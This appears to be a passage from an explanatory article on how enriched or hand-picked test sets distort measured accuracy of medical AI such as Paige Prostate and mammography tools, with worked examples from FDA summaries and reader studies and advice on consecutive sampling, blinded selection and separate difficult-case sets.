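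The mammography AI of McKinney and colleagues had a far larger drop on its harder sample, where its AUC for separating cancer from non-cancer fell by 0.071. That sample included many cancer-free women who had needed a biopsy, which is a more direct guide to what will confuse an AI than an expert's list of pitfalls.

### Paige Prostate with and without extra small tumours

Paige Prostate is an AI that marks prostate biopsy slides as suspicious for cancer or not, and points to the most suspicious spot. The FDA authorised it in 2021. The agency's decision summary, which the medical-software firm Innolitics reproduces on its website, describes an enriched test set in unusual detail.

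The developer, Paige, tested the AI on 728 slides (one per patient), 311 with cancer and 417 without. It aimed for half of the cancer slides to be challenging, which it defined as having no more than 0.5 mm of tumour, and used the same target in a separate study with pathologists. In the final set, 147 of the 311 cancer slides (47%) had tumours that small. Paige called most of the others consecutive, but it took the slide with the least tumour from each of those patients, so these slides were also harder than the cancer slides in a laboratory's daily work. Another 11 slides showed suspicious glands without a definite cancer, and Paige counted them as cancer too.

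The AI's sensitivity was 94.5% (294 of 311) and its specificity was 94.0% (392 of 417). Paige counted a cancer slide as detected only if the AI flagged it and pointed to the right place. Of the 17 misses, 9 were cancer slides that the AI called benign and 8 were slides that it flagged correctly while pointing to the wrong spot. Without the location rule, sensitivity was 97.1% (302 of 311), which is the figure to compare with most other studies of such software, because they count whole slides or biopsies.

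The decision summary breaks these results down by where the slides came from but not by tumour size, so a laboratory can't reweight them for its own mix of tumour sizes. It can still put an upper limit on the distortion. If all nine cancers that the AI called benign were tiny, the AI found 138 of the 147 tiny tumours (93.9%) and all of the larger ones. In a laboratory where 10% of the cancer slides had tumours that small, sensitivity would then be 99.4%. Enrichment by tumour size could therefore have lowered the AI's measured sensitivity by at most about 2.3 points compared with that laboratory, leaving aside chance and the choice of the least-affected slide from each patient.

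Two studies tested Paige Prostate on biopsies not selected for difficulty. *An independent assessment of an artificial intelligence system for prostate cancer detection* (Perincheri, Levi and colleagues, 2021) used 1,876 biopsies from 118 consecutive patients at Yale. *Independent real‐world application of a clinical‐grade automated prostate cancer detection system* (da Silva, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) used biopsies from 100 consecutive patients at a Brazilian hospital and scored the AI on 579 biopsied regions. Neither hospital had supplied slides for developing the AI, although Paige employees co-wrote both papers.

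| Test set | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Paige's enriched set, ignoring location | 97.1% | 94.0% |
| Yale, against the original diagnoses | 90.6% | 97.5% |
| Yale, after review of disagreements | 97.7% | 99.3% |
| Brazil, after review of disagreements | 98.9% | 93.3% |

The usually quoted figures for Yale are 97.7% and 99.3%. The AI's sensitivity on the enriched set was less than one percentage point lower than in those results. But if the Yale results are scored against the original diagnoses, the AI did better on the enriched set than on ordinary biopsies. Which comparison is fairer depends on what happened during the review.

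At Yale, the AI initially missed 46 of 489 biopsies with cancer or suspicious glands. Perincheri and colleagues found that 16 of the 46 scans were unreadable, mostly because they were out of focus, and removed them. In another 19 cases, the abnormal tissue was not on the one section scanned for the AI, whereas the Yale pathologists had examined three sections from each biopsy. Removing the unreadable scans and counting these 19 as correctly negative raises sensitivity to 97.6%. Counting the 19 as negative is reasonable, because an AI can't find cancer that is absent from its image. Removing the unreadable scans is more debatable, because the AI flagged a problem with only 7 of the 16. A laboratory without its own quality check would have missed the other nine cancers.

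The rise in specificity is harder to defend. The AI had flagged 34 biopsies that the original pathologists had not considered suspicious. Two specialists reread these without knowing the AI's answer. The AI's call counted as correct if either of them saw unusual glands, which happened in 16 biopsies. The specialists then looked again with the spots the AI had found suspicious highlighted, and another 6 calls were counted as correct. Perincheri and colleagues also removed two scans without prostate gland tissue, which left 10 false alarms.

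This is the discrepant analysis that the FDA advises against. Perincheri and colleagues added 30 random biopsies to the review so that the specialists couldn't guess which ones were in dispute. Among the 22 benign biopsies in that sample, one looked unusual to one specialist. Under the rule for the disputed biopsies, it would have counted as a miss if the AI had called it benign. At that rate, about 55 of the 1,203 benign biopsies that the AI had cleared would also have counted as misses, and sensitivity would have been below 90%. One biopsy is far too few for an estimate, but it shows that the cases nobody reviewed could change the reported sensitivity considerably.

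da Silva and colleagues handled the agreements better. They settled 41 disagreements between the AI and two pathologists with an additional antibody stain, which changed 11 of the AI's apparent false alarms into correct calls. They also stained 113 random slides on which the AI and all the pathologists had agreed, and the stain confirmed every diagnosis. Before the review, sensitivity was about 98% and specificity about 91%, so their revised figures changed much less than those from Yale.

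With the reviewed figures, sensitivity was 0.6 to 1.8 points higher on unselected biopsies than on Paige's enriched set. That difference could be due to chance, since the enriched set's 97.1% has a 95% confidence interval of about 94.6% to 98.5%. Small tumours are probably harder for the AI, because four of the five readable cancers it missed at Yale measured 1 mm or less. But it missed so few cancers overall that even a large share of small ones lowered its sensitivity only slightly. Comparing the strict 94.5% with the same studies would give a gap of 3 to 4 points, mostly because of the rule about location.

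Specificity depends only on the benign slides, so tumour size cannot explain the gap in it. Paige did not add extra benign slides that resemble cancer, and 88% of the benign slides showed no shrunken glands, precancerous changes or effects of treatment. The decision summary attributes the 25 false alarms to blur, pen marks and other artifacts. Specificity was 96.7% on slides from the hospital that had supplied the training data and 91.9% on slides from elsewhere. The outside slides came from 217 laboratories that had sent them in for an expert opinion, so their own doctors may have found some of the cases difficult. Referral may therefore have had an effect similar to hand-picking difficult cases, although no developer chose the slides for that reason.

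The two unselected sets differed in specificity by 6 points, more than either differed from Paige's set. In Brazil, more than half of the false alarms were on shrunken or wasted glands. The studies also used different software versions and scanners from the FDA study, and defined a positive biopsy slightly differently. With differences this large, the table can't be used to estimate the effect of enrichment precisely.

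A much harder kind of tissue also had a modest effect. NICE's *Clinical and technical evidence*, a British review of the product, summarises a test on 64 slides from patients treated before the tissue was taken. Treatment changes how prostate cancer looks, and Paige had not designed the AI for such slides. Sensitivity was 91% and specificity 94%, though with so few slides, the true sensitivity could easily be several points higher or lower.

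### Severe cases and healthy controls

Older research on medical tests mostly found distortion in the opposite direction, especially in case-control studies, which recruit sick and healthy people separately. In Pavlou and colleagues' description, the sick group is "the sickest of the sick", which raises sensitivity, and the healthy group is the "healthiest of the healthy", which raises specificity. Such a study is like the antibody study without the 241 borderline samples.

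Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, measured this across 184 studies with 218 evaluations of tests. They summarised each result as a diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity:

diagnostic odds ratio = [sensitivity ÷ (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity ÷ (1 − specificity)]

A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of 9 × 9 = 81. Lijmer and colleagues found that studies with a separate control group reported odds ratios three times as high as studies in ordinary clinical populations (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). Tripling the ratio would raise a test from 90% on both measures to 94% on both. A weaker test would gain more, going from 80% to about 87%. In practice, sensitivity and specificity may not improve equally, and the odds ratio does not show how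 the gain is divided.

Pavlou and colleagues also cite a 2006 analysis of 31 meta-analyses, which found that studies without consecutive sampling reported diagnostic odds ratios 1.5 times as high as studies with it. A difference of that size would raise a test's reported sensitivity and specificity from 90% each to just under 92%. For studies that paired severe cases with healthy controls, the ratio was 4.9, but the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, which is consistent with either no bias or a very large one.

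One result in the analysis showed lower accuracy. When researchers selected patients because a doctor had referred them for the test, rather than by symptoms, the odds ratio was 0.5 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 0.9), which would lower a test from 90% on both measures to about 86%. Doctors presumably refer patients when they are unsure of the diagnosis, so referral can concentrate difficult cases much as a pathologist's list of pitfalls does.

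Individual comparisons can differ by more than these averages suggest. Pavlou and colleagues describe an emergency-department study in which doctors used ultrasound to look for blood clots in leg veins. The study enrolled patients consecutively and found 70% sensitivity and 89% specificity. Other studies of the same question, without consecutive sampling, reported 100% sensitivity and specificities of 92 to 100%. They may have left out patients who were complex or hard to scan, or whose results were ambiguous. Because these were separate studies, differences in the doctors' skill or the quality of the machines could also have contributed to the gap.

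These results are all averages over many kinds of tests, mostly from before modern AI. Pavlou and colleagues expect AI to show the same bias, because developers often begin with clearly diseased and clearly healthy cases. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis of the Femoral Head* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI that detects dying bone in the hip, found the reverse. In eight studies with healthy controls, pooled sensitivity was 89% and specificity was 93%. In four studies whose controls had other diseases, which should have been harder to tell apart from dying bone, the figures were 95% and 96%, and the diagnostic odds ratio was nearly four times as high. Other diseases are unlikely to make dying bone easier to recognise, so these four studies probably had better AI, better images or more obvious cases of dying bone.

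## How do difficult test sets change comparisons between AI and clinicians?

Developers often measure how much an AI helps clinicians by running a reader study, in which several clinicians diagnose the same cases with and without the AI. A difficult test set can change the size of the measured benefit, and sometimes its direction, even though both conditions use the same cases. This can happen if the AI helps more on some cases than on others, or if clinicians read differently when they notice that many of the cases show disease.

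### A benefit concentrated in difficult cases

Suppose a pathologist working alone finds 98% of ordinary cancers and 70% of difficult ones, and an AI raises these figures to 99% and 85%. The overall gain is a weighted average, like sensitivity itself:

gain = (share of ordinary cancers × gain on ordinary cancers) + (share of difficult cancers × gain on difficult cancers)

The gain is 2.4 percentage points in the routine mix used earlier, where 10% of cancers are difficult, and 8 points in the hand-picked set, where half are difficult.

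The gain can also disappear if the same cancers are difficult for the AI. Suppose a second AI helps just as much on ordinary cancers but misses many of the difficult ones. Because the AI doesn't flag them, the pathologist clears some that would otherwise have raised suspicion, and finds only 60% of the difficult cancers.

| Sensitivity | Routine mix | Hand-picked set |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologist alone | 95.2% | 84.0% |
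| With the first AI | 97.6% | 92.0% |
| With the second AI | 95.1% | 79.5% |

The second AI looks harmful on the hand-picked set, although it would make almost no difference in routine work. A list of pitfalls can therefore exaggerate an AI's benefit or its harm, depending on whether the cases are difficult mainly for pathologists or also for the AI.

The FDA nevertheless encourages stress tests, partly because they need fewer cases. If a pathologist read separate cases with and without the first AI, a study would need about 940 cancers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain in the routine mix. With the hand-picked mix, it would need about 255. The smaller study can show that the AI helps, but a laboratory should not expect the same 8-point gain on routine cases.

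### Sixteen pathologists and Paige Prostate

Paige's reader study used a set with many small tumours. According to the FDA decision summary on Innolitics's website, 16 pathologists, 14 of them generalists, each read 527 slides, 171 with cancer and 356 without. About 46% of the cancer slides had no more than 0.5 mm of tumour, a share similar to that in the test of the software alone.

The pathologists called each slide "cancer", "no cancer" or "defer", then looked at it again with the AI's result. They deferred when they wanted extra stains, more sections or another opinion. Paige counted deferrals as positive calls, and on that basis average sensitivity rose from 89.5% to 96.8%, a gain of 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 11.4). Specificity rose from 88.4% to 89.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

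| Average calls on the 171 cancer slides | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 129.3 | 137.1 |
| Defer | 23.8 | 28.5 |
| No cancer | 18.0 | 5.4 |

Most of the cancer slides that pathologists no longer missed when they used the AI went from "no cancer" to "defer". A deferral is still useful because it leads to more tests, but the share of cancer slides that pathologists called cancer outright rose by only 4.6 percentage points.

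The benefit also depended on the pathologist. Two generalists missed about a quarter of the cancers working alone, and their sensitivity rose by 24.0 and 19.3 points. The other 14 pathologists gained 5.3 points on average, and one of the two specialists gained only 0.6. A study with more specialists would probably have found a smaller benefit on the same slides.

The decision summary doesn't give these results by tumour size either, but the counts can be used to estimate a rough range. With the AI's help, the average pathologist missed 12.6 fewer cancer slides. If all of those slides had tiny tumours, the gain was about 16 points on tiny tumours and zero on the rest, so a laboratory where 10% of cancer slides have tumours that small would gain 1.6 points overall. If the AI helped equally on tumours of every size, the gain would stay at 7.3 points. The true gain there is probably between 1.6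 and 7.3 points, unless the AI helped more on larger tumours.

The FDA expected the benefit in practice to be "substantially lower than 7.3%" per patient. It gave two reasons, neither of which was the enrichment. The study did not allow special stains or other additional tests, which pathologists use when they are in doubt. It also counted individual biopsies, whereas a patient often has 12 to 14, and several of them may contain cancer.

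The second reason can make a large difference. Suppose a pathologist misses 10.5% of cancer slides working alone and 3.2% with the AI, as in the study. If a patient has cancer on two slides and the misses are independent, the AI lowers the chance of missing both from 1.1% to 0.1%, a gain of one percentage point, compared with 7.3 points for a patient with cancer on a single slide.

The choice of slides adds to this problem. For the challenging cases, Paige chose the slide with the least tumour, but the patient's other slides may have shown much more. A pathologist who missed the tumour on that slide might still have diagnosed the patient from another one.

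The order of reading could also have exaggerated the benefit. In its radiology guidance, the FDA warns that clinicians who know they will get a second look with AI may be too ready to call a case normal the first time. It suggests randomly choosing some cases to be read only without AI, and telling clinicians which ones only after the first reading. The extra time for a second look could also exaggerate the benefit in other studies, but it is part of how Paige Prostate is meant to be used.

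### Every subtle cancer available

Van Winkel, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2021) selected cancers for difficulty more directly in *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time*. They tested an AI for digital breast tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a layered picture of the breast. They wanted 65 of the 110 cancer cases from an earlier trial. Breast radiologists rated each cancer as subtle, moderately subtle or obvious, and the researchers planned to include every subtle cancer, as many moderately subtle ones as possible, and at least five obvious ones chosen at random. They also randomly selected 65 women with benign findings and 110 with normal scans.

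Eighteen radiologists read all 240 examinations with and without the AI, at least four weeks apart. With the AI, their average AUC rose from 0.833 to 0.863, a gain of 0.030 (95% confidence interval 0.011 to 0.049). Sensitivity rose from 74.6% to 79.2%, specificity hardly changed, and average reading time fell from 41 to 36 seconds.

The gain in sensitivity would probably be smaller with the usual share of obvious cancers, because radiologists find most of those without help. Van Winkel and colleagues reported the gain in AUC by lesion type, way of displaying the AI's findings and level of specialisation, but not separately for subtle and obvious cancers, so a hospital can't work out what gain to expect for its own mix of cancers. Choosing the cancer-free women at random makes the specificity result easier to apply elsewhere, although the set still contained many more benign findings than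 ordinary screening would.

The same study compared the AI alone with the unaided radiologists. The AI's AUC was 0.840 and the radiologists' average was 0.833, and van Winkel and colleagues concluded that the AI was not inferior. But radiologists had rated the cancers as subtle, so the set was difficult by human standards. If the AI has different weaknesses, as with the slides chosen by expert disagreement, the selection lowered the radiologists' score more than the AI's. The radiologists also lacked the patient history they would normally have in the clinic. The result supports a claim of similar accuracy on this set, but not necessarily in routine screening.

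### Reading when cancer is common

Clinicians' behaviour can change even when the individual cases are no harder than usual. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covered 461,818 women in Germany, of whom 6.2 per 1,000 had breast cancer. In reader studies, cancer is far more common. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 reader studies, nearly half of them on lung cancer. On average, 49% of the cases were cancers.

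Suppose a certain shadow is 20 times as common in breasts with cancer as in breasts without it. In the German programme, a woman with that shadow would have about an 11% chance of cancer. In a test set where half the women have cancer, her chance would be 95%. Radiologists who notice how common cancer is in the test set may therefore reasonably recall women they would not recall in ordinary screening. The FDA calls the resulting error "context bias".

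In *Impact of prevalence and case distribution in lab-based diagnostic imaging studies* (2019), Gallas, Chen and colleagues measured this effect without AI. They ran five reader studies, each with 20 radiologists, comparing digital and film mammograms, and varied the share of cancers and the mix of cancer-free cases. As cancer became more common, the radiologists lowered their threshold for recalling women, so sensitivity rose and specificity fell. Their ability to tell cancer from non-cancer stayed about the same, with the AUC changing by at most 0.02.

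Willis (2012) found that the accuracy of junior doctors reading X-rays also changed with prevalence, as did the likelihood ratios. Willis thought the most plausible explanation was that the doctors adjusted their threshold according to the results of previous tests.

In an enriched set, radiologists may use a lower threshold than they do in the clinic, while the AI keeps the one its developer chose for routine use. The radiologists may then seem better at finding cancer and worse at avoiding false alarms. The AUC is a safer basis for the comparison because it doesn't depend on any one threshold.

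The same problem affects measurements of how much AI helps. In the studies that Zhao and colleagues could pool, sensitivity was 67% without AI and 79% with it, and specificity was 82% without AI and 87% with it. Both improved, so a change of threshold alone can't explain the difference. But the figures without AI came from radiologists reading test sets with many cancers, and the benefit could differ at the thresholds they use in the clinic.

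The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* excluded test sets with a cancer prevalence above 10% unless the results were weighted to match the population's prevalence. Weighting corrects for the excess of cancers, but it can't show which women the radiologists would have recalled if they had expected cancer to be rare.

### When nothing depends on the answer

Clinicians also know that their answers in a reader study won't affect any patient. *The "laboratory" effect* (2008) tested whether this matters. Nine experienced radiologists re-read screening mammograms they had previously read in the clinic, along with a common set that was new to them. They had performed better in the clinic (P = 0.035), where their results also varied less between radiologists (P < 0.01). If an AI performs equally well in both settings, a laboratory comparison would make it look better relative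 to radiologists than a clinical comparison would.

However, Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found no such drop. Ten expert readers in Australia each re-read 200 mammograms from their own past work. Their agreement with their original decisions was 0.69 to 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This was almost as high as the 0.77 for other experts who read one set twice under the same conditions. Sensitivity seemed higher in the test than in the clinic, though not significantly. Soh and colleagues suggest that radiologists in earlier studies had done better in the clinic because they had detection software or extra images there.

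The way Soh and colleagues picked the cases may explain the higher sensitivity. They aimed to give each reader 10 cancers the reader had found and 10 the reader had missed but colleagues had found. This fixed the original sensitivity at 50% in a complete set, however good the reader was. Regression to the mean would then raise sensitivity on a second reading, even if the laboratory had no effect. When five other experts read one of these sets twice, their median sensitivity was 70% each time.

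These two studies leave it unclear how much clinicians' performance changes just because they are in a study. Access to earlier images, patient history and other aids may affect their performance more. A fair comparison would give clinicians the information they normally have, even if the AI can't use it.

### The same mammograms in the clinic and in a study

A study of 758 women screened at Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden shows how much these influences can change results when combined. Half were diagnosed with breast cancer within two years of the mammogram, and the other half were healthy. The researchers had the hospital's original screening decisions from 2010 to 2013, and they asked three breast radiologists to read the mammograms again, first without AI and then with it at least six weeks later. As in Swedish screening, two radiologists read each examination, and if either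 flagged it, two radiologists discussed it.

| Reading | Cancers recalled | Healthy women not recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, no AI | 232 of 379 (61%) | 373 of 379 (98%) |
| Reader study, no AI | 307 of 379 (81%) | 255 of 379 (67%) |
| Reader study, with AI | 284 of 379 (75%) | 326 of 379 (86%) |

For the top row, the abstract gives 323 healthy women, but the results section gives 373. A count of 323 would make the specificity 85%, not the stated 98%.

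Radiologists using the AI had 6 points less sensitivity and 19 points more specificity than the same radiologists working without it, which suggests that they miss more cancers with AI. But AI-assisted reading had 14 points more sensitivity and 12 points less specificity than the original screening, which suggests that radiologists find more cancers with AI.

The researchers believe that the radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was in the study and began to recall more women. The AI did not adjust, because its threshold came from an earlier study and matched the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening. Its advice therefore moved the radiologists back towards recalling women as they usually would. After seeing the AI's result, one radiologist changed 66 readings from positive to negative and only 2 from negative to positive. Another changed 102 to negative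 and 4 to positive. In the clinic, where radiologists already clear about 98% of healthy women, an AI would have far fewer unnecessary recalls to prevent.

A specificity of 67% would be unworkable in a screening programme. At the German rate of cancer, it would lead to about 325 recalls of healthy women per 1,000 screened. The German programme recalled about 42 women per 1,000, including those with cancer.

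But a lower threshold probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If the radiologists' suspicion scores followed the equal bell curves assumed earlier, lowering the threshold enough to raise sensitivity from 61% to 81% would have reduced specificity to about 94%, not 67%. The study used different radiologists, who lacked the earlier images, biopsy history and reported symptoms available to the original ones. These differences may have made healthy breasts harder to recognise.

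The same bell curves suggest that the AI did help. If the study radiologists had raised their threshold without it until their sensitivity fell to 75%, their specificity would have been about 74%. With the AI, specificity was 86%. Some of this improvement could have come from session order, because the AI session was always second.

### Cases where the AI is wrong

Some researchers deliberately include cases the AI got wrong to see whether clinicians follow its mistakes. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a study by Taib and colleagues in which radiologists read 60 mammograms. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of them and raised a false alarm in another 14.

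On the 14 missed cancers, radiologists had a sensitivity of 71% without AI and 39% with it. Eye tracking also showed slightly fewer fixations per second with AI, which suggests a less thorough search. Taib and colleagues interpret this as automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer.

The FDA's advice against picking cases by the AI's performance is sound when the goal is to estimate average benefit. The AI was wrong on nearly half of the 60 cases, a much higher share than a useful product should produce. But selecting cases this way can show what happens after the AI makes a mistake. An ordinary sample might contain too few missed cancers to measure this.

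To estimate the effect in practice, a hospital would need to know how often the AI misses a cancer. If it misses 10% of cancers and radiologists' sensitivity on those cancers falls by 32 points, overall sensitivity drops by 3.2 points. To compensate, the AI would have to raise sensitivity on the other 90% by about 3.6 points. If it misses only 3% of cancers, the overall loss is about one point. The 32-point figure is uncertain because it comes from only 14 cases. Radiologists who see so many AI errors in one session may also trust the AI less than they would in daily work.

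The results on the 14 false alarms were more surprising. Radiologists correctly cleared 21% of these women without AI and 39% with it, even though the AI had wrongly flagged all of them. Taib and colleagues suggest that the radiologists reviewed the false alarms more quickly and superficially, but that doesn't explain why they were right more often. They may have recalled fewer women overall when they had the AI, as at Karolinska. That would lower sensitivity on the missed cancers and raise specificity on the false alarms. If so, part of the 32-point drop came from a change in their recall threshold, rather than from trusting the AI on those particular cases.

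### Contests on puzzle cases

Researchers often test language models on a different kind of selected case, the published diagnostic puzzle. *A Comparative Assessment of ChatGPT, Gemini, and DeepSeek Accuracy* (Asiri, Ishaqui and colleagues, 2026) used 138 cases from *Harrison's Visual Case Challenge*, a medical teaching book. Each case has a picture, such as a skin photograph or an X-ray, and one definitive diagnosis. The researchers first gave three models from 2025 the picture alone, then added the book's short patient history.

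| Model | Correct with picture only | Correct with picture and history |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 50.7% | 80.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.9% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.4% | 75.4% |

Asiri and colleagues tested models on diagnostic puzzles from a book, with no doctors for comparison. If doctors had answered the same puzzles, the results would have shown who was better at solving them, which is only part of diagnosis. The people who wrote the histories knew the answers, so they could include the details that mattered. In a clinic, someone has to get those details from the patient and separate them from irrelevant ones. Asiri and colleagues also couldn't rule out that the models had seen the cases during training.

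Asiri and colleagues describe their puzzle cases as classic textbook presentations that do not reflect how common each disease is. A rare disease with all its typical signs may be easier for a language model than for a doctor who has never seen a patient with it. A common disease with vague symptoms may be harder for both, but such cases make poor teaching puzzles. A model's lead over doctors on the puzzles could therefore shrink or grow in general practice, and the puzzle scores alone can't show which.

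The most serious gap is that none of the puzzles has "nothing is wrong" as its answer. Without disease-free cases, specificity cannot be calculated, and a model that diagnoses disease in every patient loses no points for it.

Suppose two models each solve 80% of the diagnostic puzzles in a test set, and a clinic then uses them on 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have a serious disease. The first model wrongly suggests a serious disease in 5% of the other patients and the second in 40%, so the first causes about 48 false alarms and the second 380. Each false alarm could lead to unnecessary tests. More puzzles of the same kind would not reveal this difference, however difficult they were. The test set would need to include patients who turned out to have nothing serious, and both the models and the doctors would have to be allowed to give that answer.

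## Which ways of selecting and protecting test cases limit the bias?

The surest way to avoid bias from hand-picking is for nobody to choose the test cases. When a study needs chosen cases, developers can limit the bias by hiding the AI's results from whoever chooses them, publishing the plan beforehand and scoring the chosen cases separately. They also have to protect the finished test set, because it loses value as they learn what is in it.

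### Taking every eligible case

For a consecutive sample, the developer writes down which slides are eligible, such as all prostate biopsies that pass the laboratory's usual quality check, and then takes every one from a fixed period. Homeyer and colleagues suggest a period such as a year, with slides taken at the point in the workflow where the AI would run. They prefer new cases to archived ones because older collections were usually assembled for another purpose. A random draw from the full list of eligible slides also works and lets a smaller sample cover the same period.

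*Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) describes a consecutive series of biopsies from ten years of routine work in Erbil, in the Kurdistan Region of Iraq. The researchers registered their protocol in advance and tested three AI models trained on Swedish and Norwegian slides to grade prostate cancer. They then released 1,017 slide images for other researchers to use, but Homeyer and colleagues advise against testing on published sets because a developer may have trained on them without realising it.

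Consecutive sampling removes the influence of anyone's opinion about which slides are difficult. It also stops developers from leaving such slides out, provided the exclusion rules are narrow. But it yields few rare cases. If a certain benign look-alike appears on one slide in 500, a series of 1,000 slides will contain two on average and has a 14% chance of containing none.

The overall figures are easier to measure. Homeyer and colleagues recommend choosing the sample size based on how wide a confidence interval the developer wants. A developer needs about 200 slides that show cancer to measure a sensitivity of about 95% to within three percentage points either way. If 20% of the slides show cancer, the test set needs about 1,000 slides in total.

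A series of cases from one hospital reflects only that hospital's patients, stains and scanners. The FDA accepts consecutive cases from each participating site, and Homeyer and colleagues want cases from several laboratories in different countries.

### Choosing without seeing the AI's answers

A consecutive series contains too few difficult cases for some studies. In blinded selection, someone chooses more of them without knowing the AI's output for any slide. The developer might write a description, such as cancers shorter than 1 mm, and ask a pathologist who has never used the prototype to search the archive for matching slides.

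Blinding prevents the most damaging kind of selection, in which slides enter the test set because the AI got them wrong. Suppose again that half the cancers in a set are difficult. If someone picks typical difficult cancers without seeing the AI's answers, the invented AI from the earlier examples finds 89.0% of the cancers in the set. If that half consists entirely of cancers the AI has already missed, it finds only 49%. Its sensitivity in routine work is 96.2% either way. Blinding also prevents the opposite trick of choosing slides that look difficult but that the AI is known to handle well.

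However, a pathologist who has watched the prototype fail on crushed tissue may remember those failures when searching for test slides, even with the software switched off. The specialists who reviewed the prototype are therefore the wrong people to pick the test slides, although they can still describe the pitfalls. Homeyer and colleagues would go further and have an independent body with no conflicts of interest carry out the whole evaluation.

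Blinding does not make the sample representative. The 89.0% is still about seven points lower than the figure for routine work, and slides that pathologists chose because they find them difficult still put pathologists at a disadvantage compared with the AI.

### A protocol published before the test

*Finding Holes* (Szolnoky, Blilie and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI for detecting cribriform growth, a sieve-like pattern in prostate cancer. The pattern indicates a worse outlook and rules out active surveillance, in which doctors monitor a cancer instead of treating it immediately.

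Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues took most of the precautions that experts recommend. They published their protocol, *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, in a journal in July 2025 and a preprint with the results, *Finding Holes*, in October. They froze the AI before the final tests, used each test set once and kept all of a patient's slides on the same side of the split between training and test data. Because they had fixed the analyses in advance, they could not improve the result afterwards by moving the threshold or reporting whichever measure looked best.

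Despite these precautions, some of the test sets were harder than routine work. A few experts set the reference standard, and to save their time, other pathologists first looked through many of the slides and flagged those that might show the cribriform pattern. The researchers then oversampled the flagged slides. Flagged slides that an expert rejected became negative cases, even though they had looked cribriform to another pathologist.

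On slides from laboratories or scanners that had also supplied training data, sensitivity was 92% and specificity 93%. On slides from elsewhere, sensitivity was 90%, but specificity fell to 70%. Szolnoky and colleagues partly blame the oversampling. They also mention the fixed threshold and the use of a different pathologist to label each of the three outside sets.

| Test set | Flagged slides oversampled? | Sensitivity | Specificity |
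|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm, Sweden | No | 88% | 95% |
| Stavanger, Norway | Yes | 100% | 84% |
| Lodz, Poland | Yes | 89% | 67% |
| Synlab, Switzerland | Yes | 73% | 96% |
| Aichi, Japan | No | 100% | 49% |

The first three rows fit the oversampling explanation, but the last two do not. Specificity was lowest in the Japanese set, where nobody had flagged slides in this way. The AI found every positive slide there and had an AUC of 0.92, so its threshold was probably too low for that hospital's slides. According to the protocol, the Swiss set included every slide from each flagged area of the prostate, so many of its negatives may have been ordinary.

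The experts also marked some negative slides as borderline. These made up 38% of the AI's false alarms but only 14% of the slides it correctly cleared, so the AI erred more often on borderline slides. If the same shares held for all the outside slides, excluding the borderline ones would raise specificity from 70% to about 76%, still far below 93%. Oversampling probably accounts for a modest part of the drop, unless many of the rejected slides were confusing without being marked as borderline.

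A protocol can therefore commit researchers to a biased sampling plan as firmly as to a good one. But Szolnoky and colleagues described the plan openly, so readers can at least examine its effect.

### A routine set and a difficult set, scored separately

A developer who wants a realistic overall figure and a precise figure for difficult cases can build two test sets. Homeyer and colleagues recommend this in their guidance for EMPAIA, a German-funded project to bring AI into pathology. The main set contains all images from routine work, without selection. Developers sample important subsets separately, make each one large enough to give its own result, and record how and why they collected it.

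Suppose the routine set has 1,000 consecutive slides containing 200 cancers, 20 of them difficult. The AI finds 192 of the 200 (96%), including 16 of the 20 difficult ones (80%). The 95% confidence interval for the difficult cancers runs from about 58% to 92%. The developer then lists all the difficult cancers in the rest of the archive and has a computer draw 200 of them. If the AI finds 160, the rate is again 80%, but the interval narrows to 74–85%.

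The 20 difficult cancers in the routine set also provide a check on the 200 in the difficult set. If the AI had found 16 of the 20 but only 80 of the 200, the slides in the difficult set would almost certainly be harder than the difficult slides a laboratory usually sees. A developer who has only a hand-picked set can't make this comparison.

Slides chosen for the difficult set should not be removed from the routine set, because that would make the routine set too easy. The two sets should also come from the same laboratories and scanners. Homeyer and colleagues warn that a subset can differ from the rest in unintended ways, for instance if slides from older patients come mostly from one scanner. An AI that performed poorly on slides from that scanner would then seem to perform poorly on older patients.

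The protocol for the cribriform study includes a similar arrangement for diagnosing prostate cancer more broadly. Several hospitals supplied consecutive cases, while laboratories in Australia and Sweden supplied collections of rare cancers and benign look-alikes. The researchers planned to analyse performance on these difficult types as a subgroup.

Scoring the sets separately keeps hand-picked cases out of the overall figure, but it doesn't correct any bias within the difficult set. A laboratory that wants to combine the two results for its own case mix still has to reweight them.

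### A locked test set can still be unrepresentative

A held-out set is a test set that developers set aside at the start and do not use until the AI is finished. It prevents them from tuning the AI to the test, but the result is still biased if someone hand-picked the cases. Adding more slides chosen in the same way would make the measured accuracy more precise but no closer to the AI's accuracy in routine work.

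Representative slides don't help either if developers keep tuning the AI on them. A test set has to be both representative and new to the developers, and each requirement needs its own precautions.

### How repeated use wears out a test set

Developers usually test more than one version of an AI. Suppose they test 20 versions on the same 400 slides, each version has a true accuracy of 90%, and the versions' errors are unrelated. The best of the 20 will score about 92.8% on average, by luck. With 4,000 slides, it would score about 90.9%. Successive versions of one AI share many errors, so the effect is usually smaller.

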